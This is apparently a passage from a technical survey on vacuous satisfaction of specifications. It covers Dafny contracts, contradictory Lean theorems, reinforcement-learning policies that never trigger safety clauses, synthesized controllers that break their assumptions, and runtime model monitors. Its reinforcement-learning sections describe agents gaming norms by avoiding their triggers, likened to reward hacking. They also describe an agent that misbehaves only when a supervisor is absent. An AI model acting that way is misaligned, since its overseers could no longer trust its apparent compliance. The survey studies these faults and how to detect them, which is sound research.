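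One can also test a contract without a reference by checking whether it rejects outputs known to be wrong. Huang and colleagues build such negative tests automatically. A language model proposes inputs, the program runs on them to produce its real outputs, and the model then suggests plausible wrong outputs for the same inputs. The method covers only deterministic programs, which always return the same output for the same input, so an exact contract would reject any other output.

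Huang and colleagues give the example of a method that returns the largest element of an array, or −1 if the array is empty. The weak contract in the table requires a non-empty array and guarantees that the result is at least as large as every element. The stronger contract has no precondition and guarantees the same thing, and also that the result is one of the array's elements if the array is not empty.

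| Input | Wrong output | Weak contract | Stronger contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 14 | admits | rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 100 | admits | rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 3 | rejects | rejects |
| [ ] | 99 | admits | admits |

Dafny can verify both contracts, but the weak one scores 1 out of 4 and the stronger one 3 out of 4. The last row shows antecedent failure in both. The empty array violates the weak contract's precondition, and the stronger contract has no clause specific to empty arrays. Adding "if the array is empty, the result is −1" to the stronger contract would raise its score to 4.

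SpecRL uses these scores to train models that write contracts for existing code. Half of the maximum reward depends on producing code that compiles and verifies, and the other half is proportional to the share of negative tests that the contract rejects. Contracts with the postcondition *true* or the precondition *false* receive no reward. On a benchmark not used in training, a 7-billion-parameter model's contracts rejected 24.3% of negative tests on average, up from 18.2% before this training, but still missed most of the wrong outputs.

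Negative tests cannot replace verification, because a contract that forbids every output would reject every negative test even though no program could satisfy it. When Huang and colleagues removed the reward for verification in an experiment with a smaller model, the average rejection rate rose from 22.2% to 29.4%, but fewer contracts passed verification than before reinforcement learning began. Removing the reward for negative tests instead lowered the rejection rate to 19.1%.

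The negative tests can also expose a weak reference. Huang and colleagues describe a method that searches a list for an item with a given name and reports whether it found one. The reference contract requires a match to exist if the method reports one. A method that always answers "not found" would satisfy this contract, so the contract rejected only two of eight wrong outputs. A model trained with a reward like Yan and colleagues' added a clause for matches in the first position, and the resulting contract rejected five. That contract already earned full reward because it was stronger than the reference. SpecRL's model could still earn more reward by strengthening its contract, and it produced one that rejected all eight by requiring the method to report a match exactly when one exists.

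The score measures how closely a contract describes the code, which may not do what the user wanted. If a bug made the search method ignore the last item, SpecRL would treat the buggy answer as correct and reward a contract that described it. Post2Exe, a check from the VeriContest benchmark, instead compares the specification with the task's requirement. *Verified but Vacuous* describes the check as turning the postcondition into a runnable test, which must accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones. Of 1,316 VCG programs that had been verified and had passed VeriContest's hidden tests, only 535 (40.7%) passed the benchmark's full set of four checks, which includes Post2Exe and a comparison of preconditions. The rest had a specification or proof that failed at least one of these checks.

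Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, write ordinary test cases as assertions in a separate Dafny method and use the verifier to check them. Dafny verifies a method call using only the called method's contract, so it must prove each assertion from that contract. Suppose a binary search should return the position of a number in a sorted array, or −1 if the number is absent, but its postcondition guarantees only that if the result is a valid position, the number is there. One test searches [1, 4, 4, 6] for 3 and asserts that the result is −1. The weak postcondition would also allow 17, which is not a valid position, so Dafny cannot prove the assertion and reports an error. The same tests catch the precondition *false*, because Dafny must prove a method's precondition wherever the method is called.

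All these methods examine finitely many cases, so they miss any weakness that those cases don't expose. Some contracts also can't be run as tests. Huang and colleagues, for example, had to exclude methods whose contracts make claims about infinitely many values. Mathematical theorems often make such claims, so finding contradictory hypotheses in them usually requires another approach.

### Hypotheses that contradict each other

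The direct way to check whether a theorem's hypotheses are contradictory is to replace its conclusion with *False* and try to prove the result. A proof shows that they are, because only contradictory hypotheses can imply *False*. A failed attempt is weaker evidence that they are consistent, since a contradiction may be hard to find. Proving consistency requires an example that satisfies all the hypotheses at once.

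*Beyond LLM Judge* describes a test that reuses a theorem's existing proof. The test replaces the theorem's conclusion with `VacQ`, an opaque statement about which Lean has no information, and checks whether the proof still compiles. If it does, the proof never depended on what the theorem claimed. It most likely derives a contradiction from the hypotheses, and any statement, including `VacQ`, follows from a contradiction. `VacQ` has much the same role as the freely varying fact x that replaces part of a temporal formula in trace vacuity.

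The Fresnel theorem, which prompted the test, comes from equation 7.13.5 of the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, an online reference work. The Fresnel integral C(z), where z = x + iy is a complex number, equals zero at infinitely many points with x and y both positive. The library lists these zeros by increasing distance from the origin and gives approximate formulas for x and y far along the list. The Lean version also assumed a list containing every such zero, but ordered it by x, with each value strictly larger than the one before.

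No such list exists, for the following reasons.

1. Some zeros lie as close as one likes to the horizontal axis, so their y values are arbitrarily small.
2. The function has a mirror symmetry. If x + iy is a zero, then y + ix is one too.
3. The mirror images therefore have arbitrarily small x values, so no zero has the smallest x.
4. A list of all the zeros in strictly increasing order of x would have to begin with the zero that has the smallest x.

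The error replaced one ordering with another that sounds reasonable. The vacuity check found it, but every other method in the comparison accepted the translation, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which judged whether the Lean statement matched the original.

The vacuity check in *Beyond LLM Judge* also runs standard proof commands that finish very easy goals, since a goal they can prove alone may be true by definition. Across three outside collections of formal statements, the combined check raised 39 flags, and expert reviewers judged 21 of them false alarms. Legitimate identities and routine results can also have very short proofs. The researchers made their checks strict because they would rather review a sound statement than miss a faulty one.

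The opaque-goal test needs a finished proof, so the researchers could not apply it to two of the three collections. It can also miss a contradiction if the proof begins by working on the conclusion. For example, the Fresnel theorem makes one claim about x and another about y. A proof that first separated the claims and then derived a contradiction under each would stop compiling once `VacQ` replaced the conclusion, because Lean cannot split an opaque statement. The test would then not flag the theorem, even though its hypotheses are contradictory. Trying to prove *False* directly from the hypotheses avoids this problem because it does not depend on how the original proof was written.

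## Learned policies that never trigger the safety clause

A reinforcement learning agent's actions help determine which states it visits, so they also affect whether the condition in a safety rule is ever met. Training can therefore produce a policy that satisfies "if P, then Q" by avoiding P, even if nobody intended that.

Bacchiani describes four ways in which engineers connect a temporal formula to reinforcement learning:

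- They can treat it as a description of the task, separate from the reward, and check the finished policy against it.
- They can turn it into a sparse reward, which the agent receives only at the end of a run and only if the run satisfies the formula.
- They can use it for shaping, which adds smaller rewards along the way for progress towards satisfying the formula.
- They can run it as a monitor beside the agent. The monitor may give the policy a memory of what has happened so far, or block actions that would break the formula.

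In all four cases, software has to evaluate the formula during the run, which it does by pairing each state of the environment with the part of the formula the run still has to satisfy. Under the rule "if *act*, then eventually *reset*", an agent that has just visited *act* must still reach *reset*, while an agent in the same place that has never visited *act* does not have to. Because the pairs differ, a policy can learn to behave differently in these two situations.

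Researchers usually summarize the finished policy by its average task reward and its satisfaction probability, the chance that a run satisfies the formula. Two policies can score the same on both even if one has never faced the situation the safety clause covers.

### Two routes across a frozen lake

Bacchiani's main example uses FrozenLake, a standard test environment in which an agent crosses a grid to a goal without falling into holes. In this version, some squares carry the labels *act* and *reset*, and the formula is:

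F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G(act → F reset)

Two routes reach the goal in eight moves without touching a hole. One crosses *act* and later *reset*, while the other never crosses *act*. Both satisfy the formula and earn the same task reward.

The strengthening mutant from model checking distinguishes the two routes. It replaces *reset* with *false*, which turns the last clause into G ¬act. The route that avoids *act* still passes, so its success didn't depend on *reset*, but the other route fails because it needed the reset.

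A policy may take different routes on different runs, so Bacchiani defines a conditional vacuity score. For a policy π and a part ψ of the formula φ, the score is:

V = 1 − Pr(the run violates the strengthening mutant for ψ | the run satisfies φ)

In other words, V is the share of successful runs in which ψ made no difference. It has no value for a policy that never satisfies the formula. Suppose an engineer watches a policy for 100 runs on a slippery version of the lake, with these invented results:

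| What happened | Runs | Satisfies the formula | Satisfies the mutant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal, never visited *act* | 60 | yes | yes |
| Reached the goal, visited *act*, then *reset* | 20 | yes | no |
| Reached the goal, visited *act*, never *reset* | 5 | no | no |
| Fell into a hole before reaching *act* | 15 | no | no |

The satisfaction probability is 80/100 = 0.8. Of the 80 successful runs, 20 needed the reset, so V = 1 − 20/80 = 0.75. V does not measure how reliably the policy responds to the trigger, because it counts only successful runs. The policy visited *act* in 25 runs and failed to reset in five of them, a failure rate of 20%. An engineer who cares about the response would want both V and this failure rate.

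### Whether the agent had an alternative

A high score is unavoidable if every safe route to the goal misses *act*. To check for this, Bacchiani computes an environmental floor, the lowest conditional vacuity that any policy can reach while satisfying the formula with at least a chosen probability. In a small environment, software can find the floor exactly by binary search, solving a linear program for each candidate score to check whether any sufficiently compliant policy scores that low. If the floor in the invented example were 0.10, the remaining 0.65 of the policy's score would be avoidable. In Bacchiani's FrozenLake, the floor is 0 because the route through *act* and *reset* is as short and safe as the other route.

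Bacchiani also compares each policy with its peers, which are other trained policies that perform about equally well. Their satisfaction probabilities must be within 0.02 of each other, and their task rewards must differ by at most 5% of the reward range. A policy's excess is its score minus the average of its peers' scores. If three peers of the invented policy scored 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, its excess would be 0.75 − 0.30 = 0.45.

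In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) calls a related behaviour "norm avoidance", in which an agent games a norm by making it inapplicable. The thesis likens this to reward hacking, where an agent earns reward in a way its designer did not intend. Alcaraz's test settings vary whether the agent or an outside source makes the norm inapplicable, and whether a fully compliant route to the goal exists. Some also include a second goal that the agent can reach only by passing through a state where the norm lapses. This gives the agent an ordinary reason to enter that state, so entering it is weak evidence of gaming. Bacchiani's scores do not distinguish such motives, because they record only that the clause was idle and whether that was unavoidable.

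### What training did to the clause

Bacchiani trained 50 FrozenLake policies with each of three rewards: the sparse reward, shaping, and the ordinary task reward, which ignores the formula. One policy trained on the task reward never satisfied the formula, so it has no vacuity score.

| Reward | Mean excess | 95% interval | Implied number that avoided *act* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | +0.237 | +0.145 to +0.325 | 44 of 50 |
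| Task only | −0.073 | −0.190 to +0.033 | 28 of 49 |
| Shaping | −0.165 | −0.270 to −0.060 | 24 of 50 |

The last column is a reconstruction. The map has no randomness, so a finished policy that always takes the same route scores either 0 or 1. Bacchiani reports a positive excess for 44 of the sparse-reward policies, and the counts in the table reproduce all three averages. If the reconstruction is right, shaping reduced the share of policies that avoided the trigger from nearly nine in ten under the sparse reward to about half.

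The sparse and shaping rewards have the same optimal policies, as proved below. The gap between them must therefore come from the learning process, because neither reward favours one route over the other. Bacchiani repeated the experiment with rewards ten times larger and ten times smaller, with a different learning algorithm, and with other learning settings. These checks make it unlikely that the result is an accident of one configuration, but it still concerns only one clause on one map.

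When two policies are equally good but only one exercises the clause, Bacchiani advises engineers to prefer that one or retrain towards it, and to add tests that force the trigger. The tests seem safer when the trigger is itself a hazard. Retraining, for example, could send a robot to the chemical store more often just to show that it washes its wheels, which few site managers would want.

In other environments the choice of reward made no difference. Bacchiani added a rule to Taxi, a standard task in which the agent picks up a passenger and drops them off. The rule says that the agent must visit the maintenance point after a maintenance warning. All 15 policies, five for each reward, completed the trip without entering the warning situation. Bacchiani concludes that the environment, not the training method, determined the clause's role. A floor of 1 would be stronger evidence, because it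 would prove that no compliant policy could trigger the warning, not just that these 15 didn't.

By contrast, policies trained on a water-tank task with the sparse reward or shaping had a vacuity score of 0, because the rules apply whenever the controller opens or closes a valve, and the physics of the tank forces it to do so. In an office task where the agent may collect coffee and mail in either order, each order went unused in roughly half of the policies, but the reward did not predict which order a policy left unused.

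Bacchiani also used environments from DeepMind's AI Safety Gridworlds, a suite of small grids that expose faults in how designers specify tasks. In Absent Supervisor, the agent must reach the goal and avoid a punishable act even when no supervisor is present. In Safe Interruptibility, it must reach the goal without pressing a button that would stop a supervisor from interrupting it. Each cell in the table describes 50 trained policies.

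| Environment | Task reward only | Sparse reward | Shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | 0.5 in all 50 | 0.5 in all 50 | 1 in all 50 |
| Safe Interruptibility | 0 in 47 of 50 | 0.5 in all 50 | 0.5 in all 50 |

A satisfaction probability of 0.5 is the best possible result in Safe Interruptibility, because an agent that leaves the button alone will sometimes be interrupted before it reaches the goal. In Absent Supervisor it is a failure, since shaping reached 1. An agent could score exactly 0.5 there if, for example, the supervisor were absent from half of the runs and the agent misbehaved in all of those. In every successful run, the supervisor would then have been present and the clause never triggered, so the agent's compliance would be entirely vacuous.

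Sometimes training produces no satisfying policy, which leaves conditional vacuity undefined. On two larger grids with ordered targets, neither the task reward nor the sparse reward produced a satisfying policy in 28 and 11 attempts, even after one million and two million training runs respectively. Shaping succeeded every time. Bacchiani treats the failures under the other two rewards as a problem with learning.

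### Why retraining without the clause can reveal nothing

To find out whether a clause influenced training, an engineer might remove it, retrain and compare the policies. Bacchiani proves that this comparison can be uninformative. The original formula is called strict and the edited one weak, because every run that satisfies the original also satisfies the edited one. In FrozenLake, removing the reset clause leaves the weak formula F goal ∧ G ¬hole.

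1. With a sparse reward of 1 for success, a policy's average reward equals its satisfaction probability. No policy can average more than 1.
2. Suppose some policy satisfies the strict formula on every run. It averages 1, so it is optimal for the strict reward.
3. All its runs also satisfy the weak formula. It therefore averages 1 under the weak reward and is optimal there too.
4. Training with either reward can end at this policy.

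Both FrozenLake routes are optimal before and after the edit, so if the two training runs produced different routes, the difference might only reflect how the learner broke a tie.

The result also covers Bacchiani's kind of shaping. Each state has a number called its potential, and at every step the agent receives a reward equal to the new state's potential minus the old one's. Over a run, the intermediate terms cancel, so these rewards sum to the final potential minus the initial one. The policy cannot affect the initial potential, and the final potential has one value for runs that satisfy the formula and a lower value for all others. The average shaped reward is therefore c + k × (satisfaction probability), where c and k are constants and k > 0, so the same policies maximize both the reward and the probability.

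Some comparisons can still be informative despite the theorem. A route that crosses *act* and never resets earns full reward only under the weak formula. If retraining kept producing that route, the clause had probably been ruling it out. But the weak reward does not favor such a route over others, so its absence would not show that the clause had no effect. The theorem also applies only when some policy satisfies the strict formula every time, and no policy does so in Safe Interruptibility, where the maximum is 0.5.

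Some edits can be ruled out before training starts. In the FrozenLake formula, replacing either *reset* with *true* or *act* with *false* makes the last clause true of every run. The two edits collide, meaning they produce the same formula, so retraining on it cannot separate the role of *act* from that of *reset*. Bacchiani looked for collisions and other defects in 173 published specifications, 149 from DeepLTL and 24 from work on reward machines. They contain 4,526 places where an engineer could make such an edit. Of these, 3,482 (77%) had a collision and 631 (14%) passed the initial screening. In the DeepLTL files, no edit passed every check. Bacchiani trained no policies on these specifications, so the figures measure how often retraining on an edited formula would be an invalid test, not how often a clause goes unused.

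A valid experiment needs objectives that cannot share an optimal policy. Bacchiani trained 50 FrozenLake policies with a formula that required a visit to *act* and another 50 with one that forbade it. An agent could fully satisfy either formula and earn the same task reward. Every policy met its own objective, and the two groups visited clearly different squares. The statistical distance between their visiting patterns was 0.618, against a threshold of 0.026 for differences due to chance. This difference was expected because the objectives required opposite behaviour. The experiment confirms that the method can detect an influence on training, but it does not establish that the reset clause had one.

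### Larger systems

Bacchiani's environments are small enough for software to compute optimal policies, floors and scores exactly. In a larger system, engineers could still estimate the vacuity score by sampling runs and checking each one against two formulas. The floor is harder to estimate because it concerns every possible policy, and Bacchiani expects that larger systems would need statistical approximations of it.

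Engineers who test cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical machinery, already look for vacuous runs in much larger models. They often write requirements in signal temporal logic, which adds measured quantities and time limits to the operators G and F. In *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016) examined simulations of a car's automatic transmission, generated by a program that searched for violations of each requirement.

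| Requirement | Vacuous runs |
|---|---|
| After a shift from gear two to gear one, no return to gear two within 2.5 seconds | 1,989 of 2,000 |
| After a shift into gear one, no shift out of it within 2.5 seconds | 1,994 of 2,000 |
| If engine speed never exceeds 4,500, vehicle speed stays at or below 85 for 10 seconds | 97 of 307 |
| Within 10 seconds vehicle speed exceeds 80, and from then on engine speed stays below 4,500 | 1,996 of 2,000 |

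Only 11 of the 2,000 runs contained the gear change that the first requirement is about. The check takes little compute, because its running time grows in proportion to the length of the run and the size of the formula.

The fourth requirement has another fault that the check understates. Its plain-language version requires the car to exceed 80 *and* then keep its engine speed low, but the formula uses "if … then" instead of "and". The formula holds if this conditional is true at some moment in the first 10 seconds, so any run that starts below 80 satisfies it at the first instant. Dokhanchi and colleagues' check counts four runs as non-vacuous because the car reached 80 in time, but if those runs started below 80, they also passed for this trivial reason.

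Search programs of this kind usually follow a robustness score, which measures how far a run is from violating or satisfying a requirement. *Interface-Aware Signal Temporal Logic* (Ferrère, Nickovic and colleagues, 2019) shows that this score can fail to distinguish a good response from a missing trigger. In the paper's example, a request occurs when one signal reaches 4, and a grant signal must then reach 4 within two time units. In one failing run, the grant signal falls 3 units short, but the standard score is only −1 because the smallest change that satisfies the formula is to lower the request signal by 1, which removes the requests.

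Their remedy is to declare which signals are inputs and which are outputs. Output robustness keeps the inputs fixed and gives −3 in this example. An infinite value means that no change in the output could affect the result, so the pass or failure is vacuous. A second measure, input vacuity, gives how much the inputs can change while a vacuous verdict is guaranteed to hold. Ferrère and colleagues tested an engine model against a rule about accelerator steps of more than 10 degrees. One test used steps of 9.95 degrees, so it never triggered the rule. The standard score of 0.08 looked like a narrow pass, but the output robustness was infinite.

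The choice of score also affected whether a search found faults. When Ferrère and colleagues expressed the pedal angle in revolutions instead of degrees, the standard score stayed at 0.028 for all 100 attempts and the search found nothing. A search guided by output robustness found a violation after 88 attempts. They also applied their method to an industrial model of a hydrogen fuel cell with almost 4,000 blocks and 400 states. Output robustness gave more informative results, but the search found no violation of the tested requirement with either score. In *RTAMT*, Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025) describe a monitoring tool that supports both new measures and connects to the Robot Operating System, a common framework for robot software.

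These measures work best when the environment produces the trigger. In FrozenLake the policy's moves determine whether *act* occurs, so an engineer would have to declare *act* as an output. Output robustness would then be finite for the route that avoids *act*, and so would not flag the pass as vacuous. Dokhanchi and colleagues' simpler check would still detect the vacuous pass, because it only tests whether the trigger occurred.

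*STADA* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that works out the distinct ways a traffic rule's condition could arise, then builds driving simulations intended to produce each one. The method was tested with two learned driving agents on rules from Virginia's traffic law. The conditions could arise in 15 physically possible ways, and the method produced 12 of them (80%) with each agent. The best alternative, which placed ten times as many vehicles at random, produced five (33%). These figures measure only whether a situation arose, not whether the agents then obeyed the rule.

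One of the three cases was missing because its condition was almost impossible to meet. The car and another vehicle had to arrive at an intersection in the same frame of a simulation that runs at 20 frames per second. When Saha and colleagues replaced "next" with "eventually", their method produced the situation with both agents.

Another case was missing from the tests because of how the agents behaved. The rule covered overtaking a vehicle by using the opposing lane, which neither agent had learned to do. The simulator gave them a route through that lane, but both stayed behind the other vehicle, so the tests produced no evidence about how either agent would overtake.

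## Systems that escape a guarantee by breaking its assumptions

Suppose a coach promises a club's owners to win a match, provided that no player gets injured. If the team is losing near the end, the coach can keep the promise by injuring one of the players. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) uses this example to describe a fault in tools that build programs automatically, which is that the programs can satisfy a guarantee by breaking its assumptions. Breaking an assumption makes the whole guarantee vacuously true, whereas the policies in the previous section only avoided triggering a single rule.

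### Why a broken assumption counts as success

Reactive synthesis automatically constructs a program from a temporal specification. The program runs indefinitely, repeatedly receiving inputs from its environment and returning outputs. The synthesis tool searches for a program that satisfies the specification whatever inputs arrive. Few useful guarantees can be met for every possible input, so engineers usually add assumptions and give the tool a formula of the form "assumptions → guarantees".

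| Assumptions | Guarantees | Assumptions → guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| hold | hold | true |
| hold | fail | false |
| fail | hold | true |
| fail | fail | true |

Standard synthesis rules out only the case where the assumptions hold and the guarantee fails, and treats the other three cases as equally good. This can cause trouble even when the environment breaks an assumption without the system's involvement. Bloem and colleagues imagine a flight control system that must work as long as fewer than 100 aircraft arrive at once. When the 101st arrives, the program is allowed to stop serving every aircraft, because the broken assumption already makes the formula true.

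A program can also cause the violation. In Bloem and colleagues' first example, r stands for a request and g for a grant:

(GF r ∧ G(r → X(¬r W g))) → G(r → X g)

The first assumption is that requests keep coming forever, and the second is that after each request, no new one arrives before a grant. The operator W, "weak until", is like U except that the second condition may never become true, in which case the first must hold forever. The guarantee is that a grant follows one step after every request.

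A program that grants each request at the next step satisfies the formula, and so does a program that never grants anything.

1. If the environment never sends a request, it breaks the first assumption.
2. If it sends one, the second assumption forbids another until a grant arrives, and no grant ever does.
3. If the environment then stays silent forever, it breaks the first assumption.
4. If it sends another request anyway, it breaks the second.

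The assumptions therefore fail on every run, and the formula is true even though the program ignores every request.

The mutation test from model checking detects this. Replacing the guarantee with *false* leaves a formula that is true exactly when at least one assumption fails. The program that never grants a request satisfies this formula on every run, but the program that grants each request does not, because its environment can satisfy both assumptions. An engineer who runs this test only after synthesis may reject one bad program and get another, so researchers have tried to exclude such programs during synthesis.

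### A stricter implication

GR(1) synthesis uses a stricter form of the implication from assumptions to guarantees. Both consist of safety conditions and requirements that something happen infinitely often. The program must keep its safety guarantees at least until the environment breaks a safety assumption.

This rules out the program that never grants. Suppose the environment sends a request at the first step and none afterward. The missing grant violates G(r → X g) at the second step, when the environment has broken no safety assumption. The environment's silence does break the assumption that requests keep coming, but that is a liveness assumption. No finite part of the run shows that violation, so it cannot excuse the missing grant.

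Bloem and colleagues then weaken the guarantee to G(r → F g), which requires a grant eventually instead of at the next step. The program that never grants passes again. Its own failure now also can't be detected at any finite step, so it never breaks a safety guarantee before the environment breaks a safety assumption.

Existing tools do produce such programs. In *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019) ran the synthesis tool slugs on a maze with three columns and two rows. Walls separate the two rows except in the middle column. A robot must visit the upper left and lower right corners infinitely often, and the specification assumes that a second robot visits the other two corners infinitely often. Neither robot can enter a cell that the other occupies.

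In the strategy that slugs produced, the first robot waits until the second has moved to the upper row, then drives to the lower left corner and stays there forever. If the second robot does not set off immediately, the first parks in the middle passage instead. In both cases the second robot can no longer visit both of its corners, so the assumption fails and the specification requires nothing more of the first robot.

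### Leaving the environment a way to comply

One remedy is to accept only assumptions that the environment can satisfy no matter what the program does. A tool can test for this by swapping the roles of program and environment and checking whether the environment has a winning strategy for satisfying the assumptions. If such a strategy exists, no program can force the environment to violate them.

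Both examples fail this check. Without grants, no environment can satisfy both assumptions about requests, and the second robot cannot visit a corner that the first one occupies. The failure is a useful warning, but rejecting every specification that fails would rule out some that have good solutions. For example, it is reasonable to assume that another robot will go on its rounds if nobody blocks it. Bloem and colleagues therefore consider the condition rather strong.

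Majumdar and colleagues restrict the program instead of the assumptions. They require that from every point a run can reach, the environment still has some way to fulfil its liveness assumptions. A robot that parks permanently in a corner violates this condition. Their algorithm produced a strategy in which the first robot waits for the second to reach the upper right corner before driving to the upper left. The two then return to the lower row in a similar way, and both keep completing their rounds forever.

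Adding another LTL formula cannot achieve the same effect, because an LTL formula applies to each run separately, while this condition concerns the choices that remain open at each point. Deleting some of an acceptable program's runs can therefore make it unacceptable, even though every remaining run was there before. The new algorithm still has the same asymptotic running time as ordinary GR(1) synthesis, which is quadratic in the number of states.

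### Ranking programs by how well they cooperate

Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer (2015), in *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis*, describe a flight stabilizer that adds small forces to the pilot's own. It must avoid jitter as long as the pilot's inputs are well behaved. But the pilot reacts to the forces on the aircraft, so the stabilizer could provoke erratic inputs, and the requirement to avoid jitter would no longer apply.

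Such programs can be ranked by which outcomes they make certain and which they keep possible. An outcome stays possible if, at every point in every run, at least one continuation leads to it. Applying this distinction to the assumptions, the guarantees and their combinations gives 14 levels of cooperation. Six of these also ensure that the guarantees hold whenever the assumptions do.

One example is a computer company with a service contract. Whenever a customer's computer breaks, the company must eventually either deliver a new one or repair the old one and provide free printing supplies. The contract assumes that every road blockade eventually clears and that a technician who can reach the computer eventually fixes it, but the company itself can block the road.

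| Company's behaviour | Guarantee | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Blocks the road and does nothing else | lost once the computer breaks | impossible |
| 2. Blocks the road but keeps sending supplies | possible | impossible |
| 3. Sends a technician with supplies, road open | certain if the assumptions hold | possible |
| 4. Blocks the road but keeps delivering new computers | certain | impossible |
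| 5. Keeps delivering new computers, road open | certain | possible |

All five behaviours satisfy "assumptions → guarantees". In the second, the guarantee stays possible because the computer may start working again by itself. The fifth behaviour is the best and the first is the worst. The third respects the assumptions and the fourth makes the guarantee certain, so an engineer has to rank those two by deciding which property matters more in the application.

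Bloem and colleagues' method finds a program at the highest level available. The program moves to a higher level if the environment's behaviour later allows it. The worst-case complexity is the same as for ordinary LTL synthesis, but in practice synthesis can take longer and produce larger programs. They left testing on industrial applications for future work.

### Requiring witnesses

Non-vacuous synthesis builds the mutation test into the search for a program. Every run of the program must satisfy the original formula, and each relevant strengthening mutant must fail on at least one run. For G(request → F grant), one such mutant is G F grant, so the program must have a run on which grants eventually stop. This excludes the lock manager that grants on a fixed timetable, because its grants never stop.

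Requiring only one witness is a weak requirement, so the method can keep searching for more interesting programs. Program A is more interesting than program B if every input sequence that produces a witness in B also produces one in A, and A has at least one additional witness.

The search for the most interesting program may never end. Consider the requirement that if a request arrives at every step forever, a grant must eventually come. Replacing the condition about requests with *true* gives the mutant F grant, so a witness is any run without a grant. Suppose a program grants only after ten requests in a row from the start. It grants on the input "ten requests, then silence", so that run is not a witness. A program that waits for eleven requests doesn't grant on that input, so it has an additional witness. Waiting for twelve adds another, and so on. A program that waits forever would violate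 the requirement, so no program is the most interesting.

If the engineer limits the number of states, only finitely many programs are possible, so there is at least one that no other program is more interesting than. There may be several such programs, each with a witness that the others lack.

Researchers tested the method on three published specifications for arbiters, which decide whose request to grant. They deleted some of the requirements and ran the synthesis on the rest. In all three cases, the method eventually found a program that also satisfied the deleted requirements. This is encouraging, but three small examples are too few to establish how often this would happen, and the method was slower on average than ordinary synthesis.

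Requiring witnesses also rules out the program that never grants, because the mutant that replaces the promised grant with *false* must fail on some run, and it can fail only where both assumptions hold. But one such run is enough to meet the requirement, and Bloem and colleagues note that, under conditions of this kind, the program may behave arbitrarily as soon as the environment departs from that run. Majumdar and colleagues' condition is stronger in this respect because it applies at every point.

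### Controllers that stop the clock

Specifications with real-time limits assume that time keeps passing, though engineers seldom write this down. Suppose a tank will overflow in one second unless a controller opens a drain. In a mathematical model, the controller could instead switch an indicator light after half a second, again after another quarter of a second, then after an eighth, and so on. The total delay always stays below one second, so the run has infinitely many steps and the tank does not overflow at any of them.

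Computer scientists call this a Zeno run. No physical device can produce one, so a safety proof that relies on it does not show that a real controller is safe.

In a timed game, the controller and its environment choose both actions and delays. *You May Delay, but Time Will Not* (2025) defines safety in such a game as staying in permitted locations on every finite or infinite run. A controller can satisfy this definition by stopping the clock. The paper therefore separately defines time-divergence, which requires every run that cannot be extended to be infinite and time to grow without limit.

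The environment can stop the clock too, and it would be unfair to hold the controller responsible for that. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Prabhu (2010), in *Timed Parity Games*, study games in which both players propose a delay and an action at each turn, and the shorter delay takes effect. An environment that proposes ever shorter delays could keep time from advancing. *Synthesis of Memory-Efficient Real-Time Controllers for Safety Objectives* (2011) handles this by assigning blame. The controller wins a run in either of two cases:

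- Time advances without limit and the objective holds.
- Time does not advance without limit, but the controller is not responsible.

A strategy is receptive if the controller can never be responsible for blocking time, whatever the environment does. The plain implication in untimed synthesis does not account for responsibility, so a program satisfies it whenever an assumption fails, even if the program caused the failure.

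Even a controller that never blocks time may be impossible to build. If it waits 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a second and so on between actions, the total time grows without limit, but the controller must act faster and faster. Chatterjee and colleagues also consider controllers that must tolerate some inaccuracy in their own timing. A controller with exact timing can win some games that none of these controllers can.

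### Checking at run time that the model still fits

Synthesis can exclude these escapes only if the specification describes the environment correctly. After deployment, a valve may stick, a sensor may drift, or a controller may move the system into conditions that the model does not cover. The safety proof then no longer applies to the machine, although it is still valid for the model.

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, developed a way to detect this while the system runs. Their example is a water tank with level x and maximum m. A controller chooses the flow f, which is positive when water enters, and makes a new decision at least every ε seconds. The model allows any flow that satisfies:

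−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε

The upper limit ensures that the tank cannot overflow before the next decision. For example, if m = 10 litres, ε = 2 seconds and the tank currently holds 9 litres, the limit is 0.5 litres per second, so at most one litre enters in two seconds.

Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the level starts between 0 and m, it stays there. The lower bound holds vacuously, under any controller, because the model stipulates that the level cannot fall below zero. The upper bound depends on the limit on f.

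An alarm that goes off when the level exceeds m would be too late, because the tank would already have overflowed. ModelPlex therefore uses three monitors that compare the system with its model. The last column continues the invented example.

| Monitor | What it checks | Example at 9 litres |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | whether the model allows the chosen action | A flow of 0.8 exceeds the limit of 0.5 |
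| Model | whether the model can explain the measured change | After one second at 0.5, the sensor reads 9.8 instead of 9.5 |
| Prediction | whether an error of bounded size could make the next state unsafe | If the real flow may exceed the command by 0.1, a command of 0.5 could bring the level to 10.2 |

When a monitor fails, a verified fallback controller takes over. In the first case, it replaces the command before it reaches the valve.

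To build the model monitor, a theorem prover starts from the statement that some run of the model leads from the previous measurement to the current one. Checking this directly would take too long, so the prover derives arithmetic conditions that imply it. For the tank, the main condition is that the new level equals the old level plus flow times elapsed time. Real measurements never match this exactly, so a usable monitor needs a tolerance. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) extends the method to inaccurate sensors and to actuators that do not carry out commands exactly.

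Combining the proof with the monitor protects against vacuity caused by contradictory conditions in the model. Such a model has no runs, so its safety proof is vacuous, but the monitor would fail at the first check because no run could match the measurement. An engineer could make the monitor always pass by loosening the model until it allowed every measurement, but then the model would include unsafe runs and the proof would fail. The combination still doesn't detect inactivity, because a controller that always chooses zero flow complies with the tank model at every step.

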